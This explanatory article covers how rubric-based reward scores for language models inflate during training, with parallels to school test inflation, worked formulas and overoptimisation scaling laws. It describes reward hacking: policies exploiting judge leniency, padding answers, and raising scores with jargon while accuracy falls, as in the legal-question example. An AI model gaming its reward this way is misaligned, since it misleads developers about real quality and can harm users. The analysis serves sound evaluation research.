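# How rubric scores lose their meaning when a learner is trained on fixed criteria, and how to detect it

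## What a rubric score is and how training can change its meaning

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading a piece of work. Rubrics come from schools, where markers use them to agree on what to look for in an essay and how much each part counts. Since 2025, developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also used rubrics in training. A judge, usually a second language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. A formula combines those decisions into a single score, and training adjusts the model being trained so that its later responses score higher.

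Developers use the score to estimate a broader quality, the target, such as whether a medical answer is correct, safe and useful to the person who asked. A score can rise by more than the target improves. Researchers who study school testing call this score inflation, and the term applies equally well to language models.

### Computing a rubric score

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since the morning, and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests frequent drinks and "some paracetamol", and advises seeing a doctor at once if the child has trouble breathing, has a stiff neck or is hard to wake. The judge marks this reply against an invented rubric of five criteria, as follows.

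| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 | Yes |
| States that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | 4 | No |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 3 | Yes |
| Advises giving fluids often | 2 | Yes |
| Uses words that a parent without medical training would understand | 1 | Yes |

The response earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 points out of a possible 15, a score of 0.73. In general, for a rubric of k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ,

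score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the paper that did most to establish rubrics as a training signal.

The aspirin criterion is worded so that a response earns points for avoiding a fault. Some rubrics instead give faults a negative weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the size of that weight to the score whenever the fault is absent, which gives the same result as rewording the criterion this way.

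Rubrics in real training runs look much like the invented one. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria. One rubric, for a question about a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood), gives five points for the correct dosing formula for sodium bicarbonate, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and fewer for showing the arithmetic or explaining why a full correction would be risky. Models trained with a generic list that applied the same criteria to every prompt, such as "the response is concise", performed worse because the list missed what each question required.

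A judge can also use a rubric more loosely, by reading all the criteria together and giving the response one overall rating from 1 to 10. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, this produced slightly better models than the weighted sum. However, it leaves no record of which criteria earned the credit, which makes it harder to find out later why a score rose.

### Preference training and the place of rubrics in it

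Preference training means training a model on judgments of which outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores new responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to favor the kinds of responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" because the reward model imperfectly imitates human preferences.

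A language model can also judge responses directly, either as a whole by unwritten standards or against the criteria listed in a rubric. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes the rubric as the standard, the judge as whoever applies it, and a reward model as having its standard implicit in its parameters. A developer can read a rubric, change a criterion's weight or see which criterion a response failed, but can't do any of this with a reward model's parameters.

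Developers began using rubrics in training because many tasks, such as giving medical advice and writing research reports, have no answer that can be checked automatically. They had already made large gains in mathematics and programming by rewarding models when the final answer matched a key or the code passed tests. Reward models can score tasks without such checks, but they need many human comparisons and tend to reward surface features such as length and formatting. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues proposed rubrics as a middle way between automatic checks and reward models.

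Gunjal and colleagues built on existing work by using rubric scores directly in reinforcement learning for expert questions. Physicians had already written rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, and other groups were trying out checklists for preference training at about the same time. The best rubric-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric.

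*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, covers later work that extends rubrics even to tasks with an answer key, for instance to penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument that reaches the right answer.

### One training step

Papers on reinforcement learning call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing responses. Most of the rubric experiments discussed here update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

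1. The policy generates a group of different responses to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 per prompt.
2. The judge grades every response, and the formula gives each a score.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The procedure makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable.

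Four answers to the parent's question might score 11, 11, 8 and 6 points out of 15, or 0.73, 0.73, 0.53 and 0.40. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The two best answers each get an advantage of +0.94, the third gets −0.47 and the weakest gets −1.41. After the update, the policy is a little more likely to write answers like the first two. The method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises the policy for differing too much from a reference copy of the model. Training repeats this step over thousands of prompts.

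Only score differences within the group affect the update. An answer that scores 0.73 becomes more likely here, but would become less likely in a group that averaged 0.85. Once every answer in a group lists the warning signs, those five points no longer distinguish the answers. The update also applies to the whole response, so if one of the two best answers contains a false statement that no criterion covers, training reinforces that statement too.

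### Constant bias, real improvement and drift

A judge can score answers too high without harming training, as long as it raises every score by the same amount. If it adds 0.1 to every score in the group above, the average also rises by 0.1, the spread stays the same, and the four advantages don't change. This bias also cancels when a developer compares the policy's scores before and after training, unless the extra 0.1 would push some scores past the maximum of 1. Training is affected when the judge raises some scores more than others. For example, if it over-credits long answers, those answers get higher advantages and the policy learns to write at length.

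To put this exactly, let S be the average score of the policy's responses and Q their average quality, and suppose that one could measure both on the same scale from 0 to 1. The over-credit is b = S − Q. Over any stretch of training,

gain in S = gain in Q + change in b

Score inflation is the last term, when it is positive. The table gives invented figures for three cases.

| Case | Score S | Quality Q | Over-credit b |
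|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias, no learning | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Constant bias, real improvement | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
| Drift | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Real improvement and drift produce the same scores here, so a developer who watches only the training score cannot tell them apart and needs information about Q from another source.

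The over-credit can grow even when nobody changes the rubric or the judge. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues train against a frozen judge, one whose parameters never change. Such a judge would give any particular response much the same score at the end of training as at the beginning, but the policy changes during training, and so do the responses it sends to the judge. The link between score and quality was established only for the responses that the earlier policy tended to write, and it need not hold for the new ones.

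The fever rubric shows how the link can weaken. Suppose that, before training, most answers that mention the child's weight also give a correct dose. The four-point criterion is then a fair sign of sound dosing advice, even though it doesn't test the dose. Training rewards mentioning weight, so the policy may come to do so in every answer, whether or not the dose is right. The judge will then correctly mark the criterion as met each time, but the four points will carry no information about dosing. The judge's own mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose it sometimes accepts "watch out for anything worrying" as a list of warning signs. This mistake affects few scores while such phrases are rare, but many more once training has made them common.

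Mahmoud and colleagues separate these faults into "rubric-design limitations" and "verifier failure" (a verifier is their word for a judge), and found evidence of both in models trained on medical and scientific rubrics. They also stress that models really improve during training while also exploiting the judge's errors. So a rising score is not in itself a bad sign. The rubric-trained models of Gunjal and colleagues also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, where learning to satisfy a lenient rubric judge would hardly have helped.

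A written rubric stays fixed until someone revises it, and concern about fixed scorers is older than rubric rewards. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, and tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

### The parallel with school tests

Schools met the same difficulty decades earlier. A high-stakes test has consequences, perhaps for a pupil's promotion or a teacher's pay, while a low-stakes test covers the same subject with few consequences. Teachers can raise high-stakes scores by teaching the subject better or by drilling the particular questions that tend to appear on the test. Researchers use low-stakes tests to check high-stakes gains because better teaching should raise both scores, while narrow drilling should raise low-stakes scores much less. The psychologist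 Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. He cited a tutoring scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test; the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 with monetary policy in mind, is broader and holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the name to any case in which people push a useful metric so hard that further gains in it stop helping or do harm. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's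 Law?* that the original pattern can be real and still depend on the arrangements in force when the data were gathered. Unlike Campbell's contractors, who knew what they were paid for, a policy can distort its score without knowing what is rewarded, because the update reinforces whatever happened to score above the group's average.

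## Stating what the score should measure and finding its weak points

Anyone who audits a score must first state what people want to conclude from it. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, call this the essential first step in finding or building an audit, and give an example of it going wrong. In the early 2000s the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law, increased pressure on American schools to raise state test scores. The board that governs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes national test, asked a panel whether and how NAEP could be used to check those scores. The panel decided that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format, difficulty and other matters could make the two trends differ. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel mistook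 the design of the state test for the target. Format is rarely part of what people want to know about a pupil's mathematics, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is a reason to doubt the score.

### Performance elements and their weights

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposes a way to compare a test with its target piece by piece. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) extends a 2006 version of this method to the school averages, growth measures and other derived scores that American accountability systems now use.

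The framework treats both the test and the target as collections of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for every aspect of performance that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Examples include knowing how to find the slope of a line and being accustomed to graphs in which every slope is positive. For a chatbot's medical answer, the elements might include correct doses, clear warnings, length and the use of headings.

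Each element has two weights. Its test weight is the sensitivity of the score to performance on that element. If the score S is any function of the performances π₁ to πₙ, the test weight of element i is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂S/∂πᵢ

or the rate at which the score changes when performance on element i changes and performance on the others stays the same. The element's target weight, written ωᵢ here, is its importance to the target. Koretz and Béguin call this the inference weight.

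A rubric score's test weights follow from its scoring formula. In the fever rubric of the previous section, raising the share of answers that list warning signs from 0 to 1 adds 5/15 to the average score, so listing warning signs has a test weight of 0.33. Several criteria may depend on the same element, in which case their weights add up, and some elements affect no criterion. Giving the correct dose of paracetamol has a test weight of zero in that rubric, even though a four-point criterion concerns dosing, because an answer meets that criterion just by mentioning the child's weight.

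The weight a test gives each topic can also differ from what its designers intended. In one test that Koretz and Béguin describe, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because question writers kept using it incidentally in algebra questions.

Comparing the two weights sorts the elements into three sets.

| Set | Test weight | Target weight | In a school test | In the fever rubric |
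|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and relevant | Above zero | Above zero | Solving linear equations | Listing warning signs |
| Relevant but untested | Zero | Above zero | A topic in the standards that never comes up | Giving the correct dose |
| Irrelevant but rewarded | Above zero | Zero | Skill at eliminating wrong options | Using vague phrases that the judge accepts as warnings |

When a score is meant to measure something broad, the test leaves out most of the relevant elements. Counting how many of a state's standards appear on its test overstates how much the test covers, because a test can include every standard and still use only a few of the many ways a pupil might meet each one.

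Incomplete coverage does little damage when the stakes are low. In Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, which can describe millions of voters by questioning a small sample. Pupils who do well on the tested part of mathematics usually do well on the rest, so the sample represents the whole. High stakes give teachers a reason to focus on the tested part, which can then improve without the rest. Koretz argued that scores inflate even when a test is "right on target" if teachers neglect other material that matters, so choosing better questions doesn't remove the problem. Koretz (2005) advised policymakers not to rely solely on aligning tests with standards, and to consider further steps such as redesigning the tests and using several measures.

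### Reallocation and coaching

Teachers can raise scores honestly by spending more time on instruction, working harder or finding better methods, or they can cheat. Koretz and colleagues describe two responses between these extremes, reallocation and coaching, which inflate scores in different ways.

Reallocation means shifting teaching time and other resources toward the content that a test emphasises. It can be an improvement if the content that gains time matters more than the content that loses it. It inflates scores when teachers take the time from elements with a substantial target weight. The US National Academies illustrate this with a hypothetical test that covers three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics. If pupils gain 8 points out of 100 on the tested three-quarters and lose 8 on the remainder, their test score rises by 8 points, but their command of the subject rises by only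 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 points.

The pupils in this example learned the tested material, and the test measured that learning correctly. The error arises only when someone treats the total as a measure of the whole subject. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) compares this to a problem that economists study in employment, where a firm rewards the measurable part of a job and the employee neglects the rest. An auditor can't detect reallocation by re-marking the same answers on the same criteria, because the gains on those criteria are real and even an excellent second marker will confirm them.

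Coaching means preparing for details of the test that don't matter to the target. Koretz and Béguin give the example of questions on the Pythagorean theorem, which relates the sides of a right-angled triangle by a² + b² = c². Question writers usually pick triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, because pupils can't work out most square roots by hand. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests therefore advised pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has memorised these can answer 10 when the shorter sides are 6 and 8 without knowing the theorem, but would be stuck if they were 4 and 6, where the answer is about 7.2.

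Coaching thus makes the score for the element misleading, as well as the total. How this appears in the framework depends on how finely the auditor divides the elements. If the auditor treats "the Pythagorean theorem" as a single element, coaching makes performance on it look better than it is. If the auditor separates "understands the theorem" from "recognises common triples", the same gain appears as real progress on the second element, which has a target weight of zero.

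Koretz and Béguin admit that the boundary between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague. The same preparation book told pupils that the sum of any two sides of a triangle must exceed the third, because the test often included this rule. The rule is correct, but drilling it while neglecting related facts counts as coaching unless the rule itself matters to the target. An auditor can expose coaching by asking for the same skill in an unfamiliar form, and reallocation by asking about the neglected material. The section on placing audit questions inside the graded test describes how researchers have written both kinds of question.

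### Teaching to the rubric

Rubrics create the same opportunities as test questions, and researchers saw teachers respond to one in Vermont in the early 1990s. The state had begun to assess mathematics through portfolios of each pupil's five to seven best pieces from the year. Markers scored each piece on seven four-point scales, four for problem solving and three for communication. For *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, Stecher and Mitchell (1995) surveyed and interviewed 20 fourth-grade teachers about how they taught under this system.

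Almost all the teachers said the rubric affected which skills they taught. It addressed all seven of the skills they named most often. They preferred tasks that allowed pupils' work to be scored on all seven, and rejected otherwise useful tasks that didn't. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't," one teacher said. Others thought some criteria made pupils write unnaturally. One criterion rewarded pupils for extending a solution to more complicated situations, which a couple of teachers considered contrived and unsuitable for their age.

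Koretz and Béguin discuss these findings as "teaching to the rubric". A rubric can lead to reallocation, in which teachers drop skills that it omits, and coaching, in which they train pupils to produce features that earn marks but have little other value.

Stecher and Mitchell also found benefits. Problem solving had not been prominent in Vermont's classrooms before the portfolios. Many teachers had only a tentative grasp of it and learned from the rubric what to look for. But the teachers with the weakest grasp also had the most reason to treat the rubric as the definition of problem solving. The study is evidence that rubrics can narrow teaching, but it relied on teachers' own reports and did not measure how much scores overstated learning.

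### The inflation formula

The previous section defined inflation as the part of a gain in the score that the gain in quality doesn't account for. The two sets of weights make it possible to trace that part to particular elements. Koretz and colleagues assume no specific rule for combining elements into a score. The simplest case adds the assumption that both the score S and the target Q are weighted sums of the same elements, with fixed weights:

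S = λ₁π₁ + λ₂π₂ + … + λₙπₙ

Q = ω₁π₁ + ω₂π₂ + … + ωₙπₙ

Let Δ stand for the change over a stretch of training. Subtracting the change in Q from the change in S gives

inflation = ΔS − ΔQ = (λ₁ − ω₁)Δπ₁ + (λ₂ − ω₂)Δπ₂ + … + (λₙ − ωₙ)Δπₙ

Each element contributes its excess weight, meaning its test weight minus its target weight, times its change.

Suppose a rubric scores research reports on four elements. Most of its points go to coverage, the share of relevant topics that a report includes, but readers care equally about all four. The table gives invented figures for a policy before and after training, with the last three columns in points out of 100.

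| Element | Test weight | Target weight | Change | Effect on score | Effect on target | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.30 | +21.0 | +7.50 | +13.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −1.0 | −1.25 | +0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.5 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| Concision | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.0 | −5.00 | +4.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +18.5 | −1.25 | +19.75 |

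The score rises by 18.5 points and the target falls by 1.25. About two-thirds of the inflation comes from coverage, which improved but counts for nearly three times as much in the score as it should. The rest comes from declines in the other three qualities, which barely lower the score. The policy has learned to write longer reports that mention more topics.

The score can be inflated even when every element improves. If coverage rose by 0.30 and each of the other elements by 0.05, the score would rise by 22.5 points, twice the target's gain of 11.25.

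When all the elements change by the same amount, however, the score is not inflated, because both sets of weights add up to 1 and the excess weights cancel. A badly weighted rubric can therefore track quality well as long as the qualities rise and fall together, as they tend to do when the stakes are low. The gaps between the weights show where the score could go wrong, but an auditor has to measure the changes in the elements to learn whether it has. The formula can also give a negative result. A policy that improved only in concision would be better than its score suggested.

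The table assumes that the judge measures each element correctly, but coaching breaks that assumption. If half of the rise in coverage came from lists of topic names that the judge accepted as discussion, true coverage would have risen by only 0.15. The score would still rise by 18.5 points, but the target would fall by 5, making the inflation 23.5 points.

Scores are not always simple sums. When a judge reads all the criteria together and gives one overall rating, the test weights are not written down, so an auditor must estimate them by altering one feature of a response at a time and seeing how the rating changes. The weights may also depend on the response, for example if a judge stops caring about extra detail once an answer seems complete. The formula then holds approximately for small changes, and the auditor would have to re-estimate the weights during a long training run.

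### Finding the weak points by following the narrowing

The formula needs a list of elements, and the most important ones are easy to miss because the test leaves them out. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013), as Koretz describes it, offers a systematic way to look for them. Test designers narrow the target in stages. They write standards, then choose which standards to test and how heavily to weight them, and then choose the content and presentation of each question. A stage creates a weak point when it narrows the test the same way every year.

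Holcombe and colleagues examined mathematics tests in New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008 and found substantial, predictable narrowing at every stage. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58% of the state's standards, while Massachusetts's covered 90%. The tests also weighted standards unevenly. One standard consistently supplied at least 15% of the points on the tenth-grade Massachusetts test.

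Questions testing the same standard were often alike. One New York standard asked pupils to apply percentages to taxes, discounts, interest and the like. Over five years, 11 of the 12 questions on it gave a starting amount and a percentage and asked for either the product or the new total. Another standard asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. Four of the five questions on it showed four such numbers and asked for the largest. Koretz points out that a teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest exponent, and to break ties by the number in front, without explaining what either means.

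In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) turned these stages into a working procedure for New York's tests. They compared the state's standards with outside frameworks, mainly NAEP's, and found the standards substantially narrower. They read each standard to see which skills it included and left out, and counted how often past tests had covered it. Finally, they put all the past questions on each standard in date order and looked for repetition.

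No study cited here has applied this procedure to a rubric pool. Its use for rubrics is an inference from the similarity between choosing test questions and writing criteria. The stages could correspond as follows.

| Stage | In a school test | In a criterion pool |
|---|---|---|
| From target to standards | The curriculum omits part of the subject | The instructions for writing rubrics omit a quality, such as concision |
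| Choosing and weighting | Some standards come up every year and others never | Some qualities have many criteria and others have none |
| Wording | A standard on percentages names only a few uses | A criterion on dosing asks for a mention of weight and ignores the dose |
| Writing the questions | The same question returns with new numbers | The same sentence pattern returns with new nouns |

Repeated templates in rubrics are similar to New York's percentage questions. If thousands of criteria begin "Mentions that…", a policy can raise its score by mentioning more things, whatever the topic. This risk is plausible wherever one language model writes all the rubrics from one set of instructions. An auditor can look for repeated templates by grouping the criteria for each element and reading them side by side.

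Near-duplicate criteria distort a rubric's weights. Suppose a rubric gives three points for advising a visit to a doctor, three for recommending professional care and three for saying when to seek medical help. One sentence could satisfy all three, so advice to seek medical care carries nine points even though no single criterion looks excessive. Adding up the points for each element of the response reveals the imbalance.

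A third weak point is that a rubric may reward a quality without penalising its excess. Almost any feature that earns points can do harm when overdone. For example, coverage can turn into padding, and caution can turn into warnings about remote dangers. For each quality the rubric rewards, an auditor can imagine an answer in which the policy overdoes it and check whether any criterion would deduct points. The section on auditing language models trained on rubric scores includes researchers' measurements of the imbalance between criteria that reward inclusion and criteria that penalise faults.

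Koretz and Béguin also recommend reading commercial preparation materials, since these show which patterns teachers already know about. For a language model, the highest-scoring responses could serve a similar purpose. If many of them share a phrase or layout that was rare before training, the auditor can check which criteria that feature satisfies. Koretz notes that in schools, predictable questions lead to inflation only if teachers notice the pattern and have a way to exploit it. Training can lead a policy to exploit a pattern without anyone noticing it, so a rubric pool may have weak points that no human reader would have spotted.

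Anyone who compares several years of tests will see recurring questions, but Koretz and Béguin warn that auditors will notice small omissions only if they keep the whole range of relevant elements in mind. It would therefore make sense to list those elements using sources other than the rubric, such as clinical guidelines or users' complaints, before opening the rubric.

### Working with an incomplete target

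No such list will be complete, and its weights will always be open to dispute. Koretz and Béguin say that target weights are usually vague, that few people specify them beyond an initial plan for the test, and that they are hard to treat mathematically. The formula above treats the weights as exact numbers, so its results are only as accurate as the auditor's estimates of them.

Official standards do not settle what a score should measure. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, at a time when each had its own standards. The employer would expect the same mathematics from all of them and would care whether they could use it in whatever form the job required. Standards also tend to omit the relative importance of the skills they list. New York's eighth-grade curriculum included a standard on the angles formed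 by parallel lines and another on representing numerical information in several ways, without indicating which mattered more. Over four years, the tests covered the angle standard six times and never covered the other.

Different users may also want the score to reward different qualities. A parent with a feverish child needs a short answer in plain words, while a doctor checking a rare drug interaction may want every detail. Equal target weights would suit neither. An auditor could use separate weights for each group of users, but would then have several estimates of how much the score has inflated instead of one.

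Disagreement about the weights affects some conclusions more than others. The table below repeats the research-report example with four target weights for coverage, and divides the remaining weight equally among accuracy, relevance and concision. The score rises by 18.5 points in every row.

| Target weight of coverage | Change in target | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.25 | 19.75 |
| 0.40 | +5.00 | 13.50 |
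| 0.55 | +11.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.70 | +17.50 | 1.00 |

The target rises only when coverage has a weight above 0.28, so a small difference in judgment about that weight can change whether the reports got better or worse. The finding that the score exaggerates the improvement is much less sensitive to the weight, and holds until coverage accounts for about 72% of what readers want. If people can't agree on exact weights, an auditor can ask them for a range and report the conclusions that hold throughout it.

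A weighted sum may be the wrong description of the target, because it lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another, and some losses can't be offset. A medical answer that gives a dangerous dose is bad no matter how many topics it covers. For faults like that, the auditor needs a separate limit on how often they may occur, and should report their frequency alongside the weighted result.

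## How the gap grows as optimisation continues

A score can predict quality well across a policy's ordinary responses and still mislead a developer who picks the highest-scoring ones. The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. The policy doesn't change, so any loss of quality comes from the selection.

### Choosing the best of n responses

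Suppose a chatbot gives the parent of the feverish child one of three kinds of answer, with these invented figures.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent, but misses one criterion | 9% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Meets every criterion, but gives a dangerous dose | 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Nothing looks wrong at first, because the average score and the average quality are both 0.53, and score and quality have a correlation of 0.65 across all answers. The next table shows what happens as n grows.

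| n | Chosen answer is excellent | Chosen answer is dangerous | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 30% | 4% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 67% | 15% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 52% | 47% | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Quality rises to a peak at n = 17 because a larger group mostly replaces ordinary answers with excellent ones. After that, few ordinary answers are left, and enlarging the group mostly replaces excellent answers with dangerous ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

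### Distance from the starting policy

To compare amounts of optimisation, researchers usually measure how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y from the new policy

where π(y) is the probability of the response under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting policy. KL is 0 when the policies are identical. A KL of 1 nat, the unit for natural logarithms, means that the new policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start. For best-of-n selection without ties, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

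Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to chart the rise and fall of quality. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised against each small model's score, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score as a reference. Under both methods, the reference score rose and then fell while the training score kept climbing.

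They fitted a formula for each method, with d = √KL as the distance. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peaks in the table.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reference score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the reference score rises and β how fast the benefit wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 for best-of-n, the score would peak at d = 2, which is 4 nats, or an n of about 150. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

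Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Penalising KL during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the reference score as stopping early, although this finding may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, that dividing a run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final reference score if α and β stayed the same.

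KL divergence measures progress within one method, but a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also move a long way in directions that don't affect quality, while a small shift in certain other directions can change its behaviour greatly.

One example shows both the problem and a weakness of the experiment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by training score was "A sponge", with a training score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. Its training score was 0.90, but its reference score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and the reference model rated it 0.55, above the sponge. The curves therefore measure agreement with a larger model that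 also makes mistakes, and they don't show how that model's ratings differ from people's.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later work supports the early rise but makes the shape of the curve after it less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so those data don't show which curve is right.

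Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic experiment with a reference model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The peak reference scores in their experiments fitted this pattern closely, although log M without the square root fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model. They tested best-of-n selection and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, but no policy training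 and no human judgments.

Quality doesn't always fall as optimisation continues. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns under best-of-n selection: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also stresses that an imperfect score doesn't have to produce any particular pattern. Quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can't. Suppose the dangerous answers in the fever example scored 0.95, and one answer in 10,000 was flawless and scored 1. Quality would rise, fall as dangerous answers were selected more often, and rise again once n was large enough to include a flawless one.

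Accuracy can also start to fall very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO on legal questions answered 50% of 84 held-out questions correctly at step 15 of 476, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The training score rose over the same steps, and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. GRPO usually averages KL over the words or word fragments in a response, so this figure may not be comparable with distances for whole responses. Still, a developer who took a small KL as a sign of safety would have missed the decline. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

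### Running out of ways to improve both

Quality can fall even if the judge makes no mistakes and both the score and the target are fixed weighted sums, as in the inflation formula. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. The situation is like walking in a walled field where the target rises toward the north and the score toward the northeast. Walking northeast raises both. If the walker then meets a wall that runs east-southeast, they can keep raising the score only by following the wall, which lowers the target.

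The walls stand for limits on what a policy can do. A length limit on research reports could be one. At first the policy might make room for more topics by cutting repetition, which improves the reports. Later it could make room only by cutting explanations that readers need, which is a form of reallocation.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of target and score in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This happened less often when the score and target pointed in similar directions. They generated the rewards at random, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often this would happen with language models.

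### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed error

Errors in the score can cause a fall too, depending on how often very large errors occur. Take a score equal to quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and let both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises with the score at the rate

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variances are equal, half of any rise in the selected responses' scores reflects better quality. More selection inflates the score but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that quality fell in their experiments for a different reason, chiefly that optimisation produced responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

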